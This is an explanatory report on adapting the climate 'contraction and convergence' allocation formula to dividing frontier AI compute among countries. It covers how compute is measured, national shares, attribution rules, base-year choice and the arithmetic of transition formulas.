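# Contraction and convergence applied to frontier AI compute

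## What is contraction and convergence, and has anyone proposed it for AI compute?

Contraction and convergence is a formula for dividing a limited quantity among countries. It comes from climate policy, where the quantity is the right to emit greenhouse gases. Governments agree on a world total that falls over time. Each country starts with its current share, and the shares shift each year until, at an agreed date, they match each country's share of the world's population. The same arithmetic would work for anything that countries can count and hold in unequal amounts, which could include compute, the computing power that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems.

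An example with two imaginary countries shows how the mechanism works. Country A has 100 million people and emits 80 units of carbon dioxide a year. Country B has 300 million people and emits 20. They agree to cut their combined emissions from 100 units to 60 over twenty years and to reach equal shares per person by the end. A has a quarter of the people, so it ends with a quarter of the 60 units, or 15, and B ends with 45. If the total and the shares both change by the same amount each year, then after ten years the total is 80 and A's share has fallen from 80% to 52.5%, so A may emit 42 units and B 38. B's allowance more than doubles over the twenty years even though the combined total falls.

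The formula begins where one simple rule begins and ends where another ends:

| Rule | A at the start | A after 20 years | B at the start | B after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage cut for everyone | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Equal shares per person from the first day | 25 | 15 | 75 | 45 |
| Contraction and convergence | 80 | 15 | 20 | 45 |

If everyone cuts emissions by the same percentage, a person in A still emits twelve times as much as a person in B at the end. Equal shares from the first day would require A to cut 55 units immediately or buy from B the right to emit them.

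### Where the formula came from

Aubrey Meyer, a musician, co-founded the Global Commons Institute in London in 1990 to campaign on climate change. According to its *Contraction & Convergence*, a collection of briefings and endorsements, the institute developed the formula between 1992 and 1995, and the Indian government introduced it in 1995.

The prevailing idea at the time was that every country should cut emissions by the same percentage. Earthbound Report's *Contraction and convergence by Aubrey Meyer* (2009), a review of Meyer's book, points out that this would require the same 60% reduction from Ethiopia or Cambodia as from the United States. Equal percentage cuts preserve the relative gap between countries' emissions, so they favor the heaviest emitters despite looking even-handed.

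Meyer reasoned that the atmosphere belongs to everybody equally if it belongs to anybody. He concluded that the only allocation the world could agree on was an equal allowance for each person, "eventually at least". Allowing for a delay made the principle something a rich country might sign. The Australian economist Ross Garnaut, in an endorsement that the Global Commons Institute reprints, treats it as an economic and political fact that the adjustment to equal entitlements will take time. The reviewer for Earthbound Report places the formula midway between campaigners who demanded justice and the economists and politicians who wanted to keep things as they were.

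(Meyer's premise does not carry over to chips unaided. Nobody made the atmosphere, whereas somebody designed, manufactured and paid for every chip, so an equal claim to compute needs an argument of its own.)

The institute's definition statement treats contraction and convergence as separate decisions. For contraction, negotiators set an emissions budget for the whole period, based on the concentration of greenhouse gases they deem safe. For convergence, they agree on a date by which countries' shares of that budget will reach equal shares per person, moving there in a straight line. The institute suggested a date between 2020 and 2050, or about a third of the way into a hundred-year budget. It also wanted countries to be able to trade their entitlements, so that a country emitting more than its allowance could pay one emitting less.

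Either decision can be made without the other. An equal percentage cut is contraction without convergence. If A and B instead kept their total at 100 and moved to equal shares, they would converge without contracting, and would end at 25 and 75. They could also converge while the total grew, and at a total of 320, A's quarter share would be the 80 units it began with. A reply to critics on openDemocracy, defending the institute's model, makes a similar point about speed, which is that the model can calculate immediate convergence within a gradual contraction if governments want it. This independence matters for AI because someone can accept the reasons for dividing compute equally and reject the reasons for having less of it in the world, or the reverse.

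### What compute is, and how to count it

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations needed to train a model. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10²⁶ FLOP has become the standard threshold at which a training run attracts additional scrutiny.

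Chips are measured by their speed rather than by a total in FLOP, so hardware needs a different unit. The usual unit is the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) equates 5,000 trillion operations per second with 5 H100s, or with 16 of the older A100s. One H100 therefore counts as about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and one A100 as a little under a third of an H100. Converting a country's chips at such rates and adding them up gives its stock in H100 equivalents.

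A stock of chips and an amount of computing work can be converted into each other given a length of time. At full rated speed, 100,000 H100 equivalents would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a less optimistic half speed, they would take about 23 days.

Developers use compute first to train a model on a very large body of data, and then to run the finished model, often in many copies at once, to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Training uses far more compute than any other single job, but inference is continuous. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) assume that OpenAI receives about 2.5 billion prompts a day and estimate that an average prompt takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, not far below the 10²⁷ that they say the largest training runs are approaching. Any proposal to share out compute therefore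 has to specify whether the total covers training, inference or both, and existing proposals differ on this.

AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to focus on compute. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in big, power-hungry buildings; the paper cites an estimate of only around 140 data centres in the largest size class in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable because "chips can be counted" and their speed and memory can be measured. Finally, very few firms make the equipment. When the study appeared, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced.

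They also point out that while one user's job occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity. By contrast, a thousand laboratories can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and none of them has any less of it. A formula for dividing something is useful only when one party's share leaves less for others, and compute fits that description best among the technical inputs to AI.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for the risk a model poses, and advises regulators to use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but the harm from a given number of FLOP depends on whether they go into, say, a weather model or a system that helps people break into computers.

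### A total cap and a per-run ceiling

People who write about AI treaties use "compute cap" to mean two things. A total cap limits the compute that all countries together may hold or use in a period. A per-run ceiling limits the size of any single training run and is the same for everyone.

Most international proposals that give numbers set ceilings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which four name thresholds. Those four would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of them would also prohibit processing speeds above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is 10,000 or 100,000 H100s at the rate given earlier. Each figure limits a particular activity rather than the world's total compute. Even the "global" cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a ban on AI systems above a certain size. *An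 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) likewise limits training runs.

Convergence cannot work on a ceiling on the size of each training run, because the ceiling is already the same for every country and leaves no national shares to bring together by a set date. If the world agreed that no run may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, a country with the hardware for a thousand such runs a year could carry out all of them and comply as fully as a country with the hardware for one.

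A limit on each company or laboratory comes closer to capping the world's total compute, but it does not cap it. The total allowed worldwide is the limit multiplied by the number of actors, so it rises whenever someone founds another company. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* considers limits of this sort, including a FLOP budget that resets at regular intervals and a cap on the hardware an actor may own.

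A total cap, by contrast, doesn't restrict how a holder uses its share, so a country with a large allowance could use all of it on one enormous run. Governments worried about the single most powerful model would want a ceiling on individual runs, perhaps alongside a total cap, while those worried about who gets to take part in AI at all would need the total cap.

### The nearest existing proposals

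No one appears to have published a proposal that fixes a world total for compute, gives each country its present share, and moves the shares to equality per person by a set year. Sastry and colleagues separately list two related ways governments might use their control over compute, which are redistributing AI development across countries and changing the overall pace of AI progress. They say they disagree among themselves about which of the uses they list are desirable.

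The proposal with the clearest overall cap is in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article by the researcher Joel Christoph that the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. Christoph models it on the European Union's emissions trading system. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers would need permits, which they could trade. The number of permits for each run would depend on a risk multiplier drawn from independent evaluations. Christoph gives no numbers, but as an illustration, a run using 10 units of compute would need 8 permits if its developer had strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, and 15 if its developer was careless and had a multiplier of 1.5.

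He does not discuss one side effect of the multiplier, which is that a fixed number of permits holds the risk-weighted total of compute steady while the physical total can change, unless the regulator keeps adjusting the supply of permits. For example, if the regulator issues 100 permits and every developer earns a multiplier of 0.8, the industry can use 125 units of compute. Holding the risk-weighted total steady may be sensible, but a country promised a fixed fraction of the world's compute would find the promise hard to check.

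Christoph is concerned about countries that have little compute. Under his proposal, the regulator auctions permits, and the revenue can pay for auditing, evaluation and other public goods in places that lack them. Developers hold the permits, and neither nationality nor population affects who gets one. He acknowledges weak points, including that developers could split a large job into pieces to stay under the threshold. He writes that "Compute is not harm", and he sees permits as one layer of regulation among several.

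Bornstein and Bedi want a permit system for a different reason, to reward efficiency. They complain that AI companies win by scale, which prices out universities and small firms and uses a great deal of electricity. Their permits would cover only the running of models, whereas Christoph's would cover only training. They fear that a blanket cap on compute for development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research.

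Their allowances come in units of power, for example one megawatt, and go free of charge to companies that use more than a set number of FLOP. A company's allocation is A = O × B × C, where O is its output, measured in FLOP used, B is a benchmark for how much power a FLOP should take, and C is an "assistance factor" that the regulator can raise for clean energy or lower for past violations. If the benchmark is 0.9 units of power per unit of computing and C is 1, two companies that each run 100 units of computing both receive 90 allowances. A company that needs only 0.6 units of power per unit of computing uses 60 allowances and can sell the other 30 to a company that needs 1.2 and therefore has to have 120.

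Although the scheme is called cap-and-trade, its formula includes no world total. O depends on how much computing companies run, so if the industry doubles its computing, the allowances double too, until the regulator tightens the benchmark. Companies that compute more also get more allowances, which is nearly the opposite of convergence. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allowances because they think OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, should not have to manage with the same number as a small company like Harvey AI. This is a persuasive objection to equal shares per company, but a weaker one to equal shares per person, which would at least grow with the number of people to be served, though a company's users may not live in the country that hosts its chips.

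The most useful part of their paper for this question is a simple calculation for a company that chooses x, the amount of computing it does, to minimize the sum of its models' error and its running cost. The error is x to the power −k, which shrinks as x grows, and the running cost is ax, so the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If the company can trade, each unit of computing uses up an allowance it could have sold at price b. The real cost of a unit therefore rises from a to a + b, and the best choice falls to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, computing drops from 10 units to about 7.

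That second expression doesn't include the size of the company's allocation. A larger allocation makes the company richer, because it sells more or buys less, but doesn't change how much it computes. If countries behaved in the same way, money would flow from A to B under convergence with free trading well before any chips did. Meyer's supporters saw that income as an advantage. Somebody who wants poorer countries to have their own data centres might not, and would have to restrict the trade. This simple model takes the price as given, whereas trading would set the price under a real cap, and it leaves out any wish a government might have to hold compute for its own sake.

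One source, the Delegation Risk Framework's web page *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, applies contraction and convergence to AI, but to allocate trust rather than compute. The page looks for lessons in climate policy and lists the formula as one of four ways to divide a budget. Its diagram has Country A on 30% and Country B on 10% in 2024, both on 20% in 2040, and both on 12.5% in 2060, which appears to put convergence before contraction. The framework's own budgets limit the risk, in dollars per month, that organisations take on when they delegate tasks to AI systems. The AI version of the formula starts from "current trust allocations" and moves towards allocations based on principle as safety methods mature. The page treats an equal share per AI system as the parallel to an equal share per person.

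That page mentions compute only as a possible basis for dividing the risk budget. An organisation that had deployed 20% of AI compute might receive 20% of the budget, an approach the page criticises for rewarding incumbents. The page also says that risk exposure is much harder to measure than carbon dioxide, which is a physical quantity. Compute itself would be easier to measure than risk exposure, but the page doesn't discuss dividing it.

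Others have described something like the end state without a route to it. A brief on governing computational resources from T20 Brasil, the forum of think tanks attached to Brazil's G20 presidency, describes an agreement meant to ensure that every country can build a strong AI economy of its own. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has floated the idea of "universal basic compute", in which everybody would get a share of the computing power behind a future model and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. That is an equal share per person with trading allowed, much as Meyer imagined for carbon. Altman made the remark on a podcast and, TechSpot reported, never gave further detail.

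## How unequal is the starting point, and what counts as a country's share?

The formula starts from present shares, so negotiators would need figures for those shares that everyone could accept. The United States clearly leads, with about three quarters of the world's AI compute, and China is a distant second. But estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 21%, depending on who is counting and what they count. That gap amounts to about three million H100 equivalents of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

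### The shares by country

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a memo in which seven research institutes urge middle-sized economies to pool their resources, puts the American share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The memo came out in November 2025, but its numbers appear to be older, since the American and Chinese figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), published that April. That paper compiled a list of 500 AI supercomputers (large groups of AI chips that work together as one machine) and added up their performance by country.

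That method can only count machines that researchers know about. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses similar data and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

Newer estimates track where the chips go instead. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, one of the last steps in making them, so customs records give a fair idea of where they go next. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combined such records with figures for domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

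If the old Chinese figure was a lower bound, a fuller count should have raised it, but it fell by a third. Timing may explain part of the drop. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, puts the United States' share of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%. The list of supercomputers may also have missed machines in the rest of the world, whose combined share is 10% in the older figures and 18% in the newer ones.

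A country's starting share depends as much on the unit of measurement as on the date. The same news report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number of chips, but its share of computing power is lower because it relies more on weaker models. The two shares imply that the average AI chip in China provides about half as much computing power as the average chip elsewhere. China's starting share would therefore be nearly twice as large under a treaty that counted chips as under one that counted operations.

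Electrical power is easier to observe from outside a building. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) finds that the United States had 9.2 of the world's 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2024, or 67%. It projects that the US share will be 73% in 2030 and China's about 5%. But chips differ in how much computing they do per megawatt, so measuring power would overstate the compute of a country with inefficient chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that a megawatt supplies about 754 H100 equivalents if the chips are Amazon's Trainium2, and about 977 if they are Nvidia's or Google's.

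Even a count of operations depends on the precision of the numbers being processed. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that China's National Data Administration puts the country's "intelligent computing power" at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at the rate for an H100 given earlier, that is about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. However, chips work faster on less precise numbers, and Epoch AI rates them by their speed on 8-bit numbers, where an H100 performs almost twice as many operations per second. If the Chinese total is also an 8-bit figure, it equals only 800,000 H100s.

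Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales by then at roughly 20 million H100 equivalents. If the estimate for China's other chips is right, China's share of that stock could be from 8% to 15%. To claim the higher figure in a base-year inventory, the Chinese government would have to declare chips smuggled into the country in breach of American export controls.

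The lowest and highest figures for China also measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025. It counts chips that mainland Chinese customers bought, which would exclude any that others bought and smuggled in. The highest figure, 21%, comes from the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan, who put the American share at only 46%, as Li (2026) reports in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. Wu referred to "global computing capacity", which may well include ordinary servers.

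| What the estimate counts | Period | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power that Chinese companies own | End of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| AI computing power that ended up in China | Since 2022 | About 10% |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers | Early 2025 | 15% |
| Number of AI chips | 2026 | About 18% |
| "Global computing capacity" | September 2026 | 21% |

### Compute per person

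The next table divides the 20 million H100 equivalents according to the customs-based shares and compares them with rounded United Nations population figures of 8.3 billion for the world, 350 million for the United States and 1.4 billion for China. The results are approximate because the shares extend into 2026, while the total stops at the end of 2025.

| | Share of AI compute | Share of population | H100 equivalents per 1,000 people |
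|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 4% | 41 |
| China | 10% | 17% | 1.4 |
| Everyone else | 18% | 79% | 0.5 |
| World | 100% | 100% | 2.4 |

The average American therefore has about 29 times as much compute as the average Chinese person and about 75 times as much as the average person elsewhere. In the two-country carbon example, a person in country A emitted twelve times as much as a person in B.

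The European Union has about 450 million people, or 5.4% of the world's population, and, by the Paris Peace Forum's figures, 5% of the compute. Contraction and convergence would therefore leave its share almost unchanged. China would gain, and nearly all of the reduction would fall on the United States.

The figure of 0.5 for "everyone else" overstates the position of most countries in that group, because the group includes Japan, Britain and the Gulf states. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* projects that the ten largest national markets will have 93% of AI data-centre capacity in 2030, leaving 7% for the rest of the world.

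It is hard to be more exact about poorer countries because comparisons tend to rely on data centres, servers or lists of supercomputers, which are only proxies for AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but one site may hold ordinary servers for banks and another hundreds of thousands of AI chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that about 60 very large sites, including some still under construction, amount to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Lists of supercomputers also mislead, since Germany, Japan and France have long been strong in scientific supercomputing but, according to Epoch AI, play only marginal roles in AI clusters.

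Without a formula, poorer countries may not catch up through cheap electricity alone. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, the World Bank economist Michael Lokshin (2026) uses a trade model of 85 countries to examine whether those with cheap electricity could export computing services. He finds that several developing economies can produce compute at low cost. But hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries, and modest problems with financing, regulation or trust are enough to cancel the advantage of cheap power. Lokshin concludes that these countries lack institutional credibility, such as stable rules and power contracts that buyers believe in. If he is right, a poor country can't count on cheap hydropower alone to raise its share much before a base year.

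### Whose compute is it?

Most of these shares are based on where the chips are located. Governments count greenhouse gas emissions the same way under the UN climate agreements, so a steel mill's emissions belong to the country where the mill is, regardless of who owns it or where the steel goes. This rule works less well for chips, because a customer on another continent can use them almost as easily as one next door.

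Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 2.5% of a world stock of 20 million. It rents 300,000 to an American AI developer, 150,000 to an Emirati firm and 50,000 to an Indian one. Half of the use comes from people in India, a fifth from the United States, a tenth from the Emirates and the rest from elsewhere. Four plausible rules give four different answers:

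| Chips count for the country | United States | UAE | India | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| where they stand | 0 | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| of their owner | 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| of whoever rents them | 300,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| of the final users | 100,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 |

The Emirates have about 11 million people, so their equal share of the 20 million would be about 27,000. If chips count toward the country where they are located, the Emirates start with 19 times that amount from this one site and have to give up nearly all of it by the convergence year, or buy allowances from others. If chips count toward their owner's country, the United States has to make the reduction. A large starting share therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, because the chips keep counting against the country every year while its entitlement shrinks.

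Negotiators would at least have to use the same rule for entitlements and compliance. If entitlements followed location but compliance followed ownership, the Emirates would receive 500,000 allowances, need none of them for this site, and be able to sell them to the American company.

The Emirates and the United States each have some control over the chips. The Emirates could cut off the electricity, and Washington could order the owner to stop serving a customer. Washington has also tried to extend its control further. A US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, extended export controls to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of advanced models trained on US-controlled hardware, unless the developer published them (CSIS, *The AI Diffusion Framework*). In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) record both where a firm has its headquarters and where its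 activity takes place, and warn that neither connection on its own establishes government control. The two can differ widely. For example, the report links companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, only one of which is hosted on Swiss territory.

Counting the world's compute by owner instead of location mostly shifts it towards the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), which reviews 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, finds that American operators account for 48% of the investment, and for 56% of the investment in AI-specific projects. If the same 56% applied to the 18% of compute outside the United States and China, the American share would rise from 72% by location to about 82% by ownership, and all countries other than those two would be left with 8%. This estimate is rough, because shares of investment may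 differ from shares of computing power and the review could not attribute a quarter of the AI investment to any operator.

Counting compute by the developer's nationality makes the distribution even more unequal. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch's database of notable models, finds that American and Chinese organisations account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Counting by where the final users are would make it less unequal. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), even though the United States and China largely control the infrastructure. But AI companies would have to report where their users are, and somebody would have to decide which country's share includes the compute used to train a model that has no users yet.

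Counting compute by location is practical because an inspector can visit a building. Counting it by ownership may be closer to what governments care about. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to restrict the access of a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute.

### All AI chips, or only the leading laboratories'?

Strictly, frontier compute is only what developers use to train or run the most capable systems, which is less than half of all AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together they had around 20–30% of the AI chips in operation. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta had perhaps another 15%. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, systems that recommend posts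 and advertisements, and AI for images or biology.

All five laboratories belong to American companies. If the formula counted only their compute and assigned it to countries by ownership or use, the United States would start with all of it. Including the leading Chinese developers would still leave most countries at zero.

The narrow definition is also hard to enforce. Google could move chips from ranking advertisements to training its next model without any change of ownership, and Epoch's researchers say they have no general definition of what counts as a frontier use. They also aren't sure whether to include the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a choice that could change those developers' totals by 10–25%. Counting all AI chips avoids these questions but restricts a lot of computing that nobody is worried about.

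The difference between the two definitions may not last. In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Within five years they use about 80% of it.

### Choosing the base year

A government that learns of a future base year has a reason to build more computing capacity before then. Fast growth makes this easier with chips than it was with power stations. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. When capacity triples in a year, two thirds of the year-end total is new, so one year's building can greatly change a country's share.

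If a country expects to have 600,000 of the world's 60 million H100 equivalents on the base date, and rushes to install another 600,000, its share rises from 1% to almost 2%. This raises its entitlement throughout the transition, though the advantage shrinks to zero by the convergence year. If every country doubles its stock, the shares don't change and the world has twice as much compute, a perverse result for an agreement meant to limit it.

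Governments can also improve their own share by holding others back. The United States restricts who may buy the most advanced chips, whereas no country could stop another from burning coal. China can't easily make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Tight export controls before the base date would lower China's entitlement for the whole transition. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicts that the United States will have 80% of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). If he is right, the United States has good reason to ask for a late base year.

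The simplest remedy is to choose a base year that has already passed. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, used 1990 for most of the countries it bound, so they could not raise their base-year emissions after the fact. Customs data would make something similar possible for AI chips from 2022 onwards. But the choice of year would still favour some countries. Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute has fallen over time, so China might ask for a date before October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. At Emberson's growth rate, the stock at the end of 2022 was less than 3% of what it was three years later, so with a base year that early, a few purchases would determine countries' shares of a much larger total.

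Another remedy is to average over several years, which makes a last-minute rush to add chips less rewarding, but the effect depends on what is averaged. Suppose the world stock triples each year, from 1 unit to 3 to 9, and a country holds 1% of it in the first two years, then rushes and holds 2% in the third. Averaging its chips and dividing by the average world stock gives 1.7%, because most of the hardware is in the last year's stock. Averaging its three yearly shares gives 1.3%. With a stock growing this fast, only the second method does much to discourage a rush.

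A past base year is hardest on countries that have only recently started building. Suppose the Emirati data centre opened in 2026 and the base year is 2023. If chips count towards the country where they are located, the Emirates would have 500,000 H100 equivalents running and no starting entitlement for them. The country would have to buy allowances for nearly all of these chips from the first day or switch them off. Averaging yearly shares from 2023 to 2026 would give the Emirates a quarter of the starting share they would get with a 2026 base year.

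Negotiators could instead give newcomers credit for data centres that they have planned but not finished, but that would reward announcements. Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes data graphics, ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world with more than 23 million H100 equivalents, which is more than chipmakers had sold to all countries by the end of that year. It attributes this total to around 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to match over 120 H100s, so the total presumably includes sites that are mostly unbuilt.

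## How does the formula move countries from today's shares to equal ones?

Once negotiators have agreed on the starting shares, the rest of the formula is a weighted average. A country's share in any year is a mix of its base-year share of compute and its share of the world's population, and population counts for more as the years pass:

allocation = cap × [(1 − w) × base-year share + w × population share]

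The cap is the world total for that year, and the two shares are the country's share of the world's compute in the base year and its share of the world's population. The population weight, w, is 0 in the base year and 1 from the convergence year onwards. If w rises in a straight line, it equals the number of years since the base year divided by the length of the transition, so in a ten-year transition it rises by 0.1 a year. Wittmann and Wolfsteiner (2023) report in *Distribution of a Global CO2 Budget*, a mathematical comparison of rules for dividing emissions, that the EU-funded climate research project LIMITS used this straight-line version.

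The allocations always add up to the cap, because the base-year shares and the population shares each add up to 100%, and so does any mix of the two. Countries also receive the same combined amount whether they join separately or as a bloc, as France and Germany might through the European Union.

### Four regions over ten years

Suppose the base year is 2026 and the convergence year is 2036. The older rounded estimates give the United States 75% of the world's compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, which leaves 5% for everyone else. The matching population shares are 4%, 17%, 5% and 74%. On a straight line, the shares of the cap change as follows:

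| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 60.8% | 39.5% | 18.2% | 4% |
| China | 15% | 15.4% | 16% | 16.6% | 17% |
| European Union | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Rest of the world | 5% | 18.8% | 39.5% | 60.2% | 74% |

In 2031, five of the ten years have passed, so w is 0.5. Half of the American base-year share is 37.5% and half of the American population share is 2%, so the American share of the cap is 39.5%. If the cap that year were 20 million H100 equivalents, the United States could hold 7.9 million.

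On these figures, the formula mainly transfers shares of compute from the United States to about 165 other countries. The US share falls by 71 percentage points over the decade, and 69 of those points go to the rest of the world. The shares of China and the European Union barely change.

China's position is less settled than the table suggests, because it depends on which estimate of its starting share negotiators accept. China would gain 7 percentage points by 2036 under the customs-based estimate of 10%, and 12 under the ownership estimate of 5%. It would lose 4 under the engineer Wu Hequan's figure of 21%. A Chinese negotiator therefore can't know whether the formula helps China until the parties agree on an inventory.

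When a country's share falls in a straight line, the proportional cut also grows each year. If the cap stays level, the American allocation shrinks by 9.5% in the first year, from 75 to 67.9 units out of 100, and by 64% in the last, from 11.1 to 4. If the rest of the world wants to use its allowances itself, its hardest year is the first, when its allocation more than doubles from 5 to 11.9 units.

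Entitlements per person also become equal late. In 2031 the United States and the rest of the world have the same share of the cap, but the rest of the world has 18.5 times as many people. Even in 2035, one year before convergence, the average American is entitled to about three times as much as the average person in the rest of the world.

### Starting each year from the year before

The Global Commons Institute wrote its own formula differently. It starts from the previous year's share and closes part of the gap that remains:

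next share = current share + f × (population share − current share)

Here f is the fraction of the gap that closes that year. An annex to the Global Commons Institute's *The Kyoto Protocol and the Emergence of “Contraction and Convergence”* (1998) explains that the institute chose this design so that each year's allocations would depend only on population figures available by then, not on forecasts. That reason is not decisive, because the base-year version can also use current population figures, as it did in LIMITS.

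A better argument for the recursive version is that it copes better when governments change the convergence date. Suppose that in 2031, with the United States at 39.5%, they postpone convergence from 2036 to 2041. Under the recursive version with a straight line, ten years now remain, so the United States gives up a tenth of the 35.5 points it still has to lose and falls to about 36% in 2032. Under the base-year version, the new date makes w for 2032 equal to 6/15, or 0.4, and the American share jumps to 46.6%. The institute evidently had revisions in mind. *Design Notes_01 CCOptions II* (2003) describes a planned version of its software that would let users change the convergence date and other settings at any later year, with effect only from that year onwards.

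The recursive version has a weakness too, because small differences in f compound. *Convergence formula*, a help page for the browser-based Java Climate Model, sets f to 1 divided by the number of years left. In the first year, a tenth of the 71-point gap closes, or 7.1 points. In the second, a ninth of the remaining 63.9 points closes, which is again 7.1 points. This reproduces the straight line exactly, and the United States reaches 39.5% in 2031.

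Wittmann and Wolfsteiner write the institute's linear option with f rising by 0.1 a year. It looks like the same straight line, but each fraction applies to a gap that has already shrunk:

| | f | Gap before the step | Points given up | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.1 | 71.0 | 7.1 | 67.9% |
| 2028 | 0.2 | 63.9 | 12.8 | 55.1% |
| 2029 | 0.3 | 51.1 | 15.3 | 39.8% |
| 2030 | 0.4 | 35.8 | 14.3 | 25.5% |
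| 2031 | 0.5 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 14.7% |

This rule and the Java Climate Model's rule are both called "linear", but at the halfway point the United States has a share of about 15% under this rule and about 40% under the Java Climate Model's.

The institute's main formula in 1998 was exponential, f = e^(−a(1 − t)), where t is the fraction of the transition that has passed and a is a number the negotiators choose. Increasing a pushes more of the change towards the end. With a = 4, f is 2.7%, 4.1%, 6.1%, 9.1% and 13.5% in the first five years. The gap left in 2031 is therefore 71 × 0.973 × 0.959 × 0.939 × 0.909 × 0.865, or 48.9 points, and adding the 4% population share puts the United States at about 53%.

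| US share | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java Climate Model, linear | 67.9% | 53.7% | 39.5% | 25.3% | 11.1% | 4% |
| Wittmann and Wolfsteiner, linear weight applied recursively | 67.9% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4% |
| Exponential, a = 4 | 73.1% | 66.2% | 52.9% | 31.3% | 9.0% | 4% |

*Convergence formula* points out that the straight line gives some countries a sharp kink in the start year, while the exponential curve avoids the kink but falls faster later. In the four-region example, the United States loses 12.3 points in the steepest year of the exponential curve, compared with 7.1 points every year on the straight line.

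The institute probably intended the less steep of the two linear readings, which runs straight from the start-year share to the population share and would leave the United States at 39.5%. Its 1998 annex mentions the linear option without giving an equation, but its definition statement also refers to a straight line. *Contraction and convergence* (Bows and Anderson, 2008), an assessment of the institute's spreadsheet, CCOptions, gives an equation for this reading. However, a careful mathematical paper prints the steeper version as the institute's formula. In a treaty on compute, the difference between the two would be almost 25% of the world's total in 2031.

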